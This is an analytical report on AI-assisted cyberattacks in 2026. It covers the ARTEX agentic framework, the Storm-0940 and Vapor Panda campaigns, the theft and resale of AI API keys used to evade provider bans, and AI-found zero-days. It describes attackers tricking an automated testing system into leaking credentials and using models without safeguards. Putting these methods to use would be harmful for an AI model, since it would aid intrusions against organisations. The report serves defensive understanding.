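The withdrawal failed to stop ARTEX, but it probably didn't cause its growth. About 830 consoles had appeared by 8 October. Fewer than ten a week were appearing in August, so nearly all of the 830 must have appeared in September and early October, at an average of roughly 140 a week. ARTEX was therefore already spreading fast when the attacks in South Korea made it famous, and the rate then rose to between 900 and 1,300 a week.

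The total is a poor guide to the number of attackers, because many of the consoles belong to researchers and professional testers. It is also a count of internet addresses, so a console that moved to a new server counts twice. Half of the consoles were reachable for eight days or less, and about 4,200 were online in the final week. But the total leaves out any console behind a firewall.

Other counts are lower, partly because they are earlier. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reported 1,465 exposed machines in early November for Censys, a company that scans the internet. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* says at least a tenth of more than 1,400 exposed copies sat alongside other malicious tools. This is only weak evidence of how many users had malicious aims, since professional testers keep hacking tools too.

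### Storm-0940 and ConnectWise

Storm-0940 is Microsoft's name for a hacking group, active since 2021, that the company considers aligned with the Chinese state. Microsoft (2024) described how the group used passwords guessed by a network of hijacked routers. In about 80% of cases, the network tried each account only once a day, which few companies would notice.

By September 2026 the group was using ARTEX against hundreds of organisations, and it had become much less patient. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that in four days ending on 14 October, the group targeted 327 accounts at eight organisations. It made more than 151,000 failed login attempts, peaking at 2,900 a minute. Nearly all of these attempts were on accounts that had already locked, and the campaign failed.

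The next day, the group turned to ConnectWise, which sells software for managing companies' computers. Its Cloud Backup service backs up customers' data in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, so customers had given it standing permission to enter their systems. With stolen Cloud Backup credentials, the group's agents could enter Microsoft 365 as the backup service. If the dental wholesaler had used Cloud Backup, a better password for its warehouse manager would not have blocked this route.

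The agents explored some customers' systems, added their own credentials so they could return, and made changes involving privileged accounts. ConnectWise shut down several services on Saturday 17 October and began to restore them the following Wednesday. The same day, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) named Storm-0940 as the attacker. Microsoft had matched internet addresses published by ConnectWise with addresses from its own investigations.

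Microsoft said the group had used ARTEX to reach more than 2,250 tenants (a tenant is one organisation's own area of a cloud service) at 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. The figure of 2,250 is best treated as the number of organisations the group tried to sign in to. The FBI said in its alert of 13 November that the attack "enabled access" to the tenants, but the copy of the alert in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins, as does The Hacker News. Microsoft has not said how many customers the group compromised, and it warned that a successful sign-in does not prove that anyone took data.

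The rate of 2,900 attempts a minute is also less informative than it sounds. Ordinary password-guessing software can work that fast without AI, and the campaign that failed peaked at the same rate. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* found records of the ConnectWise attack consistent with Microsoft's account, and described the activity as an operator steering scripted tools.

How quickly the group took control is better evidence of uplift. In several attacks, it gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. Greig quotes Microsoft as saying that most of the targeting failed, but that the group gained lasting, privileged access at "many organizations in a brief time".

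As with the ShinyHunters affiliates' stolen token, a skilled person might have been nearly as fast with one customer. But ConnectWise turned off the service two days after the group started using it, and a human team would have got through far fewer customers in that time. The stolen credentials gave the group access, and the agents probably let it do more with that access before the credentials stopped working.

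### Vapor Panda

CrowdStrike saw another China-linked group start a campaign with ARTEX two days after the attack on ConnectWise began and nine days after the developer withdrew ARTEX. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) says that the group connected ARTEX to DeepSeek and another commercial model. The group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days.

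News reports disagree about how many targets the attackers broke into. The headline of Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) gives 140 compromised targets. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine, and its later article says the attackers got far enough at those nine to plant malware. Nine is the safer figure, but it is a minimum because CrowdStrike can confirm only what it has evidence of.

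| Campaign in October 2026 | What the attackers tried | Confirmed break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940's password guessing | 327 accounts at eight organisations | None |
| Storm-0940's attack through ConnectWise | More than 2,250 tenants | Several customers; Microsoft gave no total |
| Vapor Panda | More than 200 organisations | Nine |

Nine out of 200 may be a good result for a spy agency if the nine are well chosen, even though it is less than 5%. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the group gained deep access to the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, probably compromised a third, and broke into an interior ministry in the Middle East. The evidence is better than usual because the attackers' server sometimes exposed their tools and target files, and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work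 from it. But Bot Mutiny notes that CrowdStrike cited no confirmation from a victim or a government.

The group had been spying on governments and think tanks for years. Cornelißen (2026), in *ARTEX*, reports that the group probably used ARTEX to gain more access in less time, rather than to carry out a new mission. This is labour uplift for people who already knew how to hack.

The FBI reports that Chinese models are the most common in attackers' copies of ARTEX, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, which are capable and cheap, and showed no visible safeguards against this kind of work. DeepSeek could close hackers' accounts on its own service, but it has published the weights of many of its models, so a determined group could still run one itself or rent it from another host.

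### The warnings of November and December 2026

The FBI's alert of 13 November covered only ARTEX. On 30 November, CISA warned about the whole class of tools, which it calls agentic offensive frameworks. It said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) extended the bureau's warning to the whole class and added law enforcement to the list of targets.

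*FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that the FBI uses the term "super intelligence" because an executive order required the bureau to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". The term does not describe how capable the attackers' models are.

It is hard to tell from these warnings how big the problem is. The FBI named no victims and announced no arrests. CISA gave no total and didn't separate attempts from break-ins, and a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

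CISA said that the frameworks have given attackers speed and scale but have not changed the techniques they use or the flaws they target. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, found similar descriptions in alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany. CISA's account strongly supports the incremental reading, because the agency had worked on the incidents itself and had no product to defend.

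The FBI went further, saying that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. This is compatible with CISA's view, since an old technique can be new to the person using it. But groups that had been hacking since 2021 ran the two campaigns with the most published detail, so those campaigns don't support the FBI's claim. The South Korean case could support it, but CrowdStrike did not know who was behind it.

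Speed and scale can also change which victims are at risk. CISA noted that attackers with these frameworks try a wider variety of routes into each organisation, and the FBI found ARTEX especially good at exploiting neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. Suppose the dental wholesaler built a separate ordering page for one chain of clinics in 2017 and forgot about it. A human thief with forty other wholesalers to rob might never look for that page, but an agent can check everything. The flaw in the page would be ordinary, but the wholesaler could no longer rely on thieves deciding that a thorough search wasn't worth their time.

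Standard defences still worked in some of the cases the FBI studied. Security software on the victims' machines blocked the attackers' agents when they tried to move to the servers that control a network's logins.

### The trade in stolen access

Attackers who prefer an American model can use someone else's account. According to Anthropic, this access most often comes from customers who have accidentally left their access keys in public code, phone apps or websites. Criminals search for these keys, test them and sell them through brokers. Some keys go to resellers who offer cheap access to AI and switch to a new key whenever one stops working.

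A stolen key can be resold, but it can be worth more to an attacker who uses it, because it helps hide the attacker and the owner pays for the computing. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one company's key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and continued an attack on a nonprofit. The hacktivist GTG-50029 also used stolen keys and mixed its requests in with the owners' normal traffic.

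The case of GTG-50020 shows how valuable stolen access to AI models has become. This Russian-speaking criminal used to attack hotel-booking and financial technology platforms, and in one intrusion stole about 26 gigabytes of data, hoping to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The criminal then moved on to the AI industry and tricked one vendor's automated testing system into revealing its credentials, including keys the vendor used to reach several providers' models.

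The attack then switched to the stolen keys automatically, so the vendor was soon paying for attacks on itself and others. Next the criminal tried a similar approach on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those attempts succeeded.

The stated goal was to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. Anthropic stresses that the keys were stolen from its customers' systems, not its own. That is a fair defence of its security, but it also makes the problem hard for a provider to fix, because preventing such thefts depends on how carefully thousands of other companies protect their keys.

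GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. The software it gave customers also stole their Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers for malicious use. Anthropic describes a related scheme in which the malware stays on the victim's computer, so the thief also gets any login that replaces a stolen one.

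Neither case shows how large the market is. Anthropic doesn't say how many keys were stolen or estimate how much hacking depends on them. But it does say that several criminal groups now pursue AI access as their only goal, which suggests that other people are willing to pay for it.

### What enforcement can still achieve

Closing an account still stops the work an attacker is doing through it, and the investigation may uncover victims whom the provider can warn. Anthropic closed the ShinyHunters affiliates' accounts and warned victims. But a ban is a poor remedy for stolen access. If the provider cancels a stolen key, the customer needs a new one, which the thief can also take unless the customer has fixed the leak. Attackers who lose access to Claude altogether can connect the same framework to DeepSeek.

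Bans and other controls matter most when an attacker has no good substitute for the model. Anthropic found no hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in the eight months its report covers, though some misuse may have gone unnoticed. GTG-50020 never gained access to the unreleased one. Closely guarding a few leading models looks much more achievable than policing every model an attacker might use. The benefit of guarding them lasts until someone publishes the weights of a model that is equally useful for hacking.

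ARTEX is weak evidence that taking down code is futile, though it is often treated as proof, because only the original developer withdrew anything. People were still copying the English translation on GitHub more than six weeks later. If GitHub had removed the translation and its copies as well, casual users might have found ARTEX harder to get and to keep up to date, but legitimate testers would have lost it too. Storm-0940 had been using ARTEX since September and would hardly have been affected.

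Removal would probably do more good in the first weeks, before many people have a copy. In August, fewer than ten new ARTEX consoles were appearing each week, so there were far fewer copies to deal with. But ARTEX would have looked then like one more security tool with a few bad users, and HexStrike, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI were already available.

Monitoring by potential victims works whichever model or framework the attacker uses, but lists of known addresses are not enough. ARTEX runs on the attacker's server, so victims won't find an ARTEX program on their own machines. The Hacker News reports that ReversingLabs studied 184 builds from 11 versions of the framework and found agents replacing blocked addresses within minutes. The FBI published a long list of suspicious addresses in December, but told companies to check them before blocking any, because innocent services may now be using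 them.

An attack's behaviour changes less from one version to the next. The FBI describes ARTEX as noisy, with rapid bursts of traffic that may well set off alarms, but the intruder may have finished before anyone responds. The FBI therefore advises companies to let software cancel compromised logins and cut off affected machines automatically, and to have people review the decision afterwards. At the dental wholesaler, a false alarm might hold up deliveries for a morning, but that would be far better than losing four thousand practices' bank details. Finding someone to set up the system would be harder than coping with such delays.

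Quick reporting also helps when many organisations depend on one supplier. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes Countershift, an FBI programme that aims partly to get news of possible break-ins to people who can respond immediately, though the programme is too new to judge.

The companies best placed to interrupt these attacks may now be those whose systems the attacks pass through, rather than those that supply the AI. Microsoft can see failed logins across many customers, whichever AI model the attacker uses, and account lockouts did more to hinder Storm-0940's password guessing than any AI company did. ConnectWise could act even more directly, by turning off a single service to close the route to all its customers, but this left customers who had done nothing wrong without cloud backup for days.

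## Finding unknown software flaws with AI

Most of the attackers described so far got in with stolen passwords or through software flaws that already had a fix. An organisation can defend against both by adding a second login check and installing updates promptly. Neither measure protects against a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker knows about it or has a fix. A thief with a zero-day in the dental wholesaler's firewall could get in even if the company did everything right.

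Few attackers have had a zero-day to use. Google counted 100 held by attackers in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek, which are small numbers given how much software exists. In 2025, 43 of them were in products made for businesses, and attackers often targeted the networking and security appliances that protect company networks. Security Affairs' *Google GTIG* identifies those who had them as governments that bought spyware from firms such as Intellexa, espionage groups linked to China, and some criminal gangs, including the one behind the Clop ransomware.

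Exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a way in, were also expensive. An attack on a modern browser usually needs several flaws used in sequence. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) prices one such chain, which the security company XBOW built in six days with a publicly available model, at $250,000.

According to Anthropic, hacking operations used to be limited by the supply of working exploits and of skilled people to use them. Agents have already eased the shortage of people. If they also made zero-days easy to get, ordinary criminals could break into well-maintained systems, as expected under the growing-danger reading.

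### How a model spots faulty logic

Software makers have long used automated tools to look for flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program huge amounts of odd input to try to make it crash. A static analyser reads the code without running it and looks for patterns known to be dangerous. Both are much worse at catching a program that works as written but follows a bad rule.

Suppose the wholesaler's ordering system requires a second proof of identity from everyone, but a programmer exempted the warehouse's label printer, assuming nobody would impersonate it. The flaw causes no crash, and no single line of code looks dangerous. A language model can infer from the login code, much as a human reviewer would, that the programmer meant to check everyone and that the exception defeats that purpose.

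Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks the leading models are increasingly good at finding unknown software flaws, though they still struggle with the complicated permission rules in large companies' software. Some attackers have tried to improve a model's results with a library of more than 85,000 past flaws, which a Chinese bug-reporting platform collected between 2010 and 2016.

### The criminal zero-day of May 2026

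In May 2026, Google reported that it had for the first time found attackers with a zero-day exploit that it thought AI had helped to develop. The exploit was a script that got past an administration tool's second login check by taking advantage of a mistaken assumption about trust that the developer had written into the code. Several prominent criminals had joined forces to use the script against many organisations at once. Google told the developer about the flaw and believes it "may have prevented" the attack.

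The invented severity score is the most persuasive evidence Google gives. Security researchers grade published flaws on a standard scale from 0 to 10. This flaw hadn't been published, so it had no official score, and an attacker has little reason to score a flaw he plans to exploit. A model might well add a score because it learned from many public write-ups that include one. The score makes it very likely that a model wrote the script, but it doesn't show whether a person or a model found the flaw.

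The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password, so the gang could have attacked only those users of the tool whose passwords it had or could get.

Stolen passwords are plentiful, and the second login check makes most of them useless. For organisations that ran this tool, the flaw would have removed that check, the protection they had most reason to rely on. But the flaw was in one product, and an organisation that kept the tool off the open internet would have been much harder to reach.

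### GTG-10007 and APT45

GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking espionage group with two undergraduates among its members, searched more systematically. Anthropic calls the group's set-up an "exploit foundry". AI agents examined the software of network appliances, guessed at possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested it on copies in the group's own lab, revising the code after each failure. The agents kept working while the group's members were away.

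One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. That figure isn't comparable to the 90 zero-days Google counted in all of 2025, because Google counts flaws that attackers have used on victims. Anthropic calls the group's findings "possible" zero-days, and many may have turned out to be harmless or already known.

The group's more worrying research included a study of a major security product, of the kind companies install to detect intruders. The group used its lab to confirm several previously unknown flaws in the product. It also built working exploits for several families of appliances, and separately tried to break into the same kinds of appliances at government organisations in multiple countries. Some of the group's break-ins began with its automated exploits and others with weak or stolen passwords. Anthropic does not say whether any of them relied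 on a flaw the group had discovered.

North Korea's APT45 has used AI to work on known flaws rather than to search for zero-days. Google saw the group send a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse published flaws and check whether sample exploits worked. Google thinks this gave APT45 a larger stock of exploits than it could have managed without AI. This labour uplift endangers anyone who is slow to install updates.

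Google also caught a group it calls UNC2814 asking Gemini to look for flaws in TP-Link router software. Google did not report that the group found any.

### Suspected, confirmed and used

A model can suggest flaws much faster than anyone can check them. Even finished exploits often fail, and Markovic reports that defenders face a flood of AI-written ones "that are claimed to work but don't". How much a zero-day matters therefore depends on how far it has progressed from a suggested flaw to a working exploit.

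In two cases, attackers used unknown flaws against real victims. The hacktivist GTG-50029 used the undocumented WordPress flaw to create an administrator account on other people's websites without needing a password. The second case involves Cairn, one of the free frameworks that CISA warned about. After a day of failed attempts to break in, agents directed by Cairn exploited a zero-day in an AI program for medical imaging, according to *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026).

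| Flaw | How far it got | Did AI find it? |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-10007's dozen or more in network appliances | Suspected | Yes |
| GTG-10007's several in a security product | Confirmed in the group's lab | Yes, in research that people had set up |
| The criminals' flaw in an administration tool | Working exploit, possibly never used | Google believes AI helped |
| GTG-50029's flaw in WordPress | Used on at least four websites | Unclear |
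| The flaw in the medical imaging program | Used in real attacks | Possibly, during the attack |

The imaging case may be the most important of these. A day of failures followed by a zero-day is what one would expect if the agents had exhausted the usual methods and then looked for a new flaw. If that is what happened, attackers no longer have to find or buy an unknown flaw before starting an attack.

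The type of program would still matter. Specialists have spent decades searching Windows and the big browsers for flaws, while far fewer people have probably examined a specialised medical program. AI agents make it worthwhile to search software that no human expert would have bothered with, including many programs used in hospitals.

### Did attackers use more zero-days in 2026?

If AI were giving attackers many more zero-days, one would expect attackers to exploit more of them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, reports that attackers exploited 22 in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. Kidwai (2026), in *Google Issues Ominous Warning*, an article prompted by Google's November report, gave the August figure as over 20 and described about eight a month as the rate at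 the same time a year earlier.

The average rose from eight a month to 11 in January to August 2026. That is an increase of more than a third, too large to call marginal, as Woollacott (2026) does in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, but an unusual August accounts for about half of it. The other seven months averaged between nine and ten, not far above the rate of just over eight a month in 2023, when language models were much worse at finding flaws. August could be the start of a steep climb or just a bad month, and a single campaign that chains flaws together can add several to the count.

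Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a flaw only if somebody maliciously exploited it before a fix was public, and it revises its totals as investigators discover older attacks. A group could therefore hold many unused zero-days without affecting the figures. GTG-10007's lab findings don't count unless someone catches them in use, and the criminals' flaw from May may not count either. Some of an increase may also come from better detection, because defenders who search harder will catch more of the zero-days already in use.

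### How much of the rise is due to AI?

In Google's data, exploitation of n-days, flaws that the maker has already disclosed and usually fixed, grew more than exploitation of zero-days. Attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws, counting both kinds, in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is about seven more a month, three of them zero-days. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes the company as attributing the increase to fast attacks on high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

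AI is a plausible cause of the n-day increase. When a company releases a fix, anyone can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw. This used to take a specialist some time, but a model can do much of it quickly. The framework Google found on the exposed server did this with popular web applications, so the first fully automated exploitation Google saw targeted flaws that already had fixes.

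Google says only that it is "possible" that attackers find AI more useful for known flaws (n-days) than for discovering unknown ones (zero-days). One exposed server and APT45's thousands of requests show that attackers are trying AI on n-days, but not how many of the 141 flaws they exploited with it.

There is much less evidence on zero-days. Even if AI had found every flaw in the table that attackers used on victims, that would explain very little of the rise. Attackers also have other sources of zero-days. In August, investigators reported that Lazarus, a North Korean group, had used a Windows zero-day against defence organisations after approaching people with fake job offers. The summary by CERT-EU, which protects EU institutions from cyberattacks, does not mention AI.

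AI probably explains some of the growth in attacks on recently patched flaws, but nobody has shown that it explains much of the growth in zero-days. The share of zero-days found with AI could be higher than the public evidence shows, because attackers would have no reason to announce that they had used it.

The number of new flaws disclosed each month is more dramatic but a worse guide to misuse. It more than doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and AI surely contributed. But Antipov (2026), in *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей*, points out that automatic numbering inflates the total. About 5,000 of the entries from those eight months mention the core of the Linux operating system, and Google knew of no exploited zero-day among them. Attackers used only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

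However, the flaws attackers did use were more serious. Google rated 75 of those exploited in the first eight months of 2026 as high-risk, compared with 28 in all of 2025 (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). High-risk flaws are those attackers can exploit reliably and widely, so this rise matters more to potential victims than the doubling in disclosures.

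### Defenders are looking too

Defenders can run the same search and fix what they find. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck said that AI had so far helped people research flaws more than exploit them. According to *Les failles de sécurité détectées par l'IA*, 1.3% of the flaws found with AI had been exploited, about the same share as for flaws that people find by other methods.

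Google has an agent called Big Sleep that looks for flaws and another system, CodeMender, that repairs them automatically. They have sharply increased the number of security bugs fixed in its Chrome browser. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google* (2026) reports that two versions released in June 2026 fixed 1,072, while the previous 23 versions, over two years, fixed 1,036. Most of those bugs would probably never have helped an attacker, but attackers' agents can no longer find the ones Google has removed. A browser has a finite number of bugs, although new code keeps adding more.

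Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered would let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the rest. Google thinks this is mainly because researchers point their AI agents at the most critical software, so the difference doesn't necessarily show that AI is especially good at finding dangerous flaws. Google also warns that the public data miss many of AI's discoveries, because the records have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix their own services without publishing anything.

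AI companies can give defenders a head start by holding back their strongest models. In lab tests, an unreleased Anthropic model built five working exploit chains against targets including Chrome, Safari, Windows and Linux, and the flaws Anthropic reported now have fixes (The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026)). The head start may be short, since news that XBOW had built a Chrome exploit with a public model came out the same month.

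In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSouza (2026), predicts that code will become harder to exploit than ever once developers build AI checks into their work, but he calls the transition "a critical window of risk". His prediction is plausible for Chrome, but less convincing for products whose makers have neither Google's money nor its control over when customers update.

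### The wait for the update

A fix protects customers only once they install it, and attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw. In early 2026, an AI research agent called Hacktron discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software that let anyone run commands without logging in. BeyondTrust released a fix in February. Within four days of the announcement, Google saw a group exploiting the flaw, and within a week five more groups were doing the same. Some stole data, and some used the victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency.

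There is no sign that these attackers needed AI. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Google treats attacks on AI-discovered flaws as an early indicator, not an established trend. The agent's discovery was not a mistake, because someone malicious might have found the flaw later. But the more flaws defenders find, the more updates they have to publish, and after each update attackers can try to exploit the flaw before customers install the fix. AI can speed up the attackers more easily than it can get busy companies to restart their firewalls for an update.

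Even a prompt update can come too late if attackers find the flaw first. Citrix fixed two zero-days in its NetScaler networking products in September 2026, after attackers had begun exploiting the flaws. Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, advised customers to look for signs of a break-in before updating, because the update might not remove an intruder who was already inside.

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes the Chrome team using AI to speed up its updates as well as to find flaws. At the dental wholesaler, the warehouse manager's browser can update itself. The firewall probably has to wait for a Saturday when the one person who looks after the computers is free, which is too long if attackers need only four days. The ordering page from 2017 may never get a fix, because the wholesaler has forgotten it exists.

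## What the counts of incidents show

The cases so far show what particular attackers have done with AI, but not how common such attacks are or how fast they are growing. Of the two largest public collections, *AI Hacking Incidents* lists attacks that somebody has written about, while a study by Anthropic covers accounts the company has banned.

### 289 published attacks

Miessler (2026) explained in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* that he had built *AI Hacking Incidents* from published reports over the previous few weeks. By 17 November 2026, it listed 289 attacks since the start of 2023. Each entry is one operation for which an AI provider, security firm, government or the press has said that the attacker used AI, or given credible grounds to suspect it.

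| Year | Attacks listed | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

"Attack work" means AI carried out part of the attack itself. AI ran 25 of the 289 attacks on its own and 67 semi-autonomously. In the other 197, it only assisted a person.

Miessler grades 146 entries as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. A suspected case may rest on thin evidence or on the attacker's own boast. The grades measure how certain it is that the attacker used AI, not how much the AI helped.

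Only 57 entries have two or more independent publishers, so at least 89 of the confirmed cases don't. These cases may well be accurate, but when the evidence is a provider's own records, nobody else can correct a mistake. Another 31 entries are known only through other incident databases, which also have gaps. MIT's analysis of one of these, the AI Incident Database, depends on voluntarily submitted reports that a language model then classifies.

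Few of the early entries describe what most people would call hacking. All five for 2023 involve faked faces or voices, including a call about a fake kidnapping. So do at least ten of the 27 for 2024, including an attempt to imitate the boss of Ferrari. Another five for 2024 cover the state-linked groups that OpenAI and Microsoft named together that February, so a single announcement accounts for nearly a fifth of the year's total.

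The list also gives every operation the same weight, so one fake phone call to an executive counts as much as a campaign against hundreds of organisations.

### How much of the rise could be reporting?

The 177 attacks listed for 2026 occurred over 321 days. At the same rate, the full year would have about 201, or 2.5 times as many as 2025. Attacks in which AI did attack work would reach about 90, nearly seven times as many as in 2025.

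Suppose attackers used AI in 800 attacks each year and publishers wrote up 10% of them in 2025, which would produce the 80 entries on the list. If publishers then wrote up 25% in 2026, the list would gain 200 entries even though the number of attacks stayed the same. An increase from 10% to 25% is quite possible in a year when security firms were looking harder for AI and the FBI and CISA began issuing alerts about attack frameworks. The growth in the total is therefore weak evidence that attacks have become more common.

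The change in the kind of attack is harder to attribute to changes in reporting. Suppose there were 800 attacks each year, and AI did attack work in 130 of them. Writing up 10% of all attacks in 2025 would give the 13 such entries listed for that year, but writing up 25% of all attacks in 2026 would give only about 33. To reach 90, publishers would have had to write up 69% of the attacks in which AI did attack work and only 17% of the rest. After treating both kinds alike in 2025, they would have become about four times as likely to publish the more striking kind. The 800 is invented, but the fourfold change is the same for any starting total.

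The kinds of incidents publishers choose to report may have changed a good deal. In 2024, it was news that a state hacker had asked ChatGPT to fix a script. By September 2026, Google's chief analyst assumed that every attacker used AI, so a case like that was hardly worth reporting. But publishers were already keen to report autonomous attacks in 2025, when GTG-1002 made headlines around the world. Their preference for such attacks cannot explain the rise unless it became much stronger within a year. If it only doubled, the true share of attacks in which AI did attack work would still have risen from 16% to about 29%.

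Exaggeration could account for some of the rest. The list relies on publishers to describe how independent the AI was, and they sometimes overstate it, as Unit 42 did when it wrote that an attacker had breached a company "autonomously". If AI only assisted a person in 20 of the 79 cases in 2026, the share would fall from 45% to 33%, still twice the figure for 2025.

Agents very probably took on more of the hacking in 2026. Investigators working for victims saw them do it, and free frameworks had made it much easier. But the 45% figure covers only attacks that somebody chose to publish, and agents' share of all attacks that use AI is probably lower.

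### 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these users did nothing that would have made the news, so the sample depends much less on which cases make a good story.

Anthropic describes the 832 accounts as a subset of those it banned, but does not give the total. They are not a random sample of misuse, because Anthropic's automated safeguards or investigators had to notice each account, and the researchers then kept only those with enough detail to match against the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Someone who asked one suspicious question and left would probably not be among them.

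The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

- Threat, up to 35 points, covers the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Claude itself grades the skill, from the user's requests and tools.
- Vulnerability, up to 35 points, covers how far the model could help with the harm requested. Tools that can automate actions, such as Claude Code, score highest.
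- Impact, up to 30 points, covers the harm that the AI's help did or could have done.

Guru and colleagues add the parts of the score together, so an account can score fairly high without a known victim. A user who built working malware but was banned before using it still gets points for intent and for the model's help. They acknowledge that the score therefore does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It helps identify which accounts deserve attention but does not measure damage.

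Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks:

| Use | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Disguising code or files | 65% |
| Collecting data from a victim's machine | 56% |
| Disabling or weakening security software | 55% |
| Moving deeper into a victim's network | 6.5% |

The last row covers only 54 accounts, but they had the highest average risk of any group the researchers identified by technique. About 80% of all the accounts used Claude Code, so access to an agent did not distinguish the dangerous users.

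The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, which attracted more attention than any other finding. Guru and colleagues think the increase suggests that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations with less effort.

"Medium risk or higher" sounds more alarming than it should, because almost no accounts were rated above medium. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study of break-ins, includes an analysis of 793 accounts from the first eleven months of Anthropic's data. Fewer than 1% of them, or at most seven, were rated high or critical. Unless Anthropic changed its scoring afterwards, nearly all of the rise came from accounts moving from low to medium.

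A rising share of medium-risk users also doesn't show that their number rose. If Anthropic had banned 33 medium-risk users out of 100 in the first period and 33 out of 59 in the second, their share would have risen from 33% to 56% while their number stayed the same. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. A company that gets better at spotting intruders inside a network will ban more of them, even if there are no more to find.

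The other evidence is a shift towards activity inside victims' networks. The use of AI to find accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9% between the two periods, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic's shorter summary, presents this shift as one of the main results. The full study calls it a "subtle directional shift" and reports that the concentration of AI use in the early stages of attacks stayed stable all year. The more cautious description fits the numbers better. The direction does match later reports in 2026, when Anthropic and others described many more attacks run by agents.

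Verizon used the accounts to examine whether AI was helping attackers use unusual techniques. Its researchers looked up how many known malicious programs and hacking tools already used each technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Research released around the Black Hat security conference in August similarly suggested that AI was adding speed and scale to methods defenders already faced, according to THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026).

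This supports the incremental reading, but the test could not have found much else, because MITRE ATT&CK lists only techniques that people have already seen. It has no entry for an agent that links the stages of an attack and decides what to do next. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, so its list of techniques would not have shown what made it unusual.

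### Biases that change

Many victims never report an attack, and Verizon still finds a "culture of secrecy" around break-ins. This makes any count too low, but it distorts the trend only if the share of victims who keep quiet changes. If half of all victims kept quiet in both 2025 and 2026, the number of published attacks would still grow at the correct rate.

The growth probably looks faster than it was, for several reasons. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which tracks news about AI failures and misuse of all kinds, finds that such incidents seem to be getting more press attention, although they have fallen as a share of all AI news. Miessler compiled his list in late 2026, when a minor case from 2023 would have been harder to find than one from the previous month. He also invites submissions, so publicity may lengthen the list. Schneier (2026), in *Tracking Incidents of Hacking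 Using AI Tools*, pointed readers of his widely read security blog to it a week after its launch.

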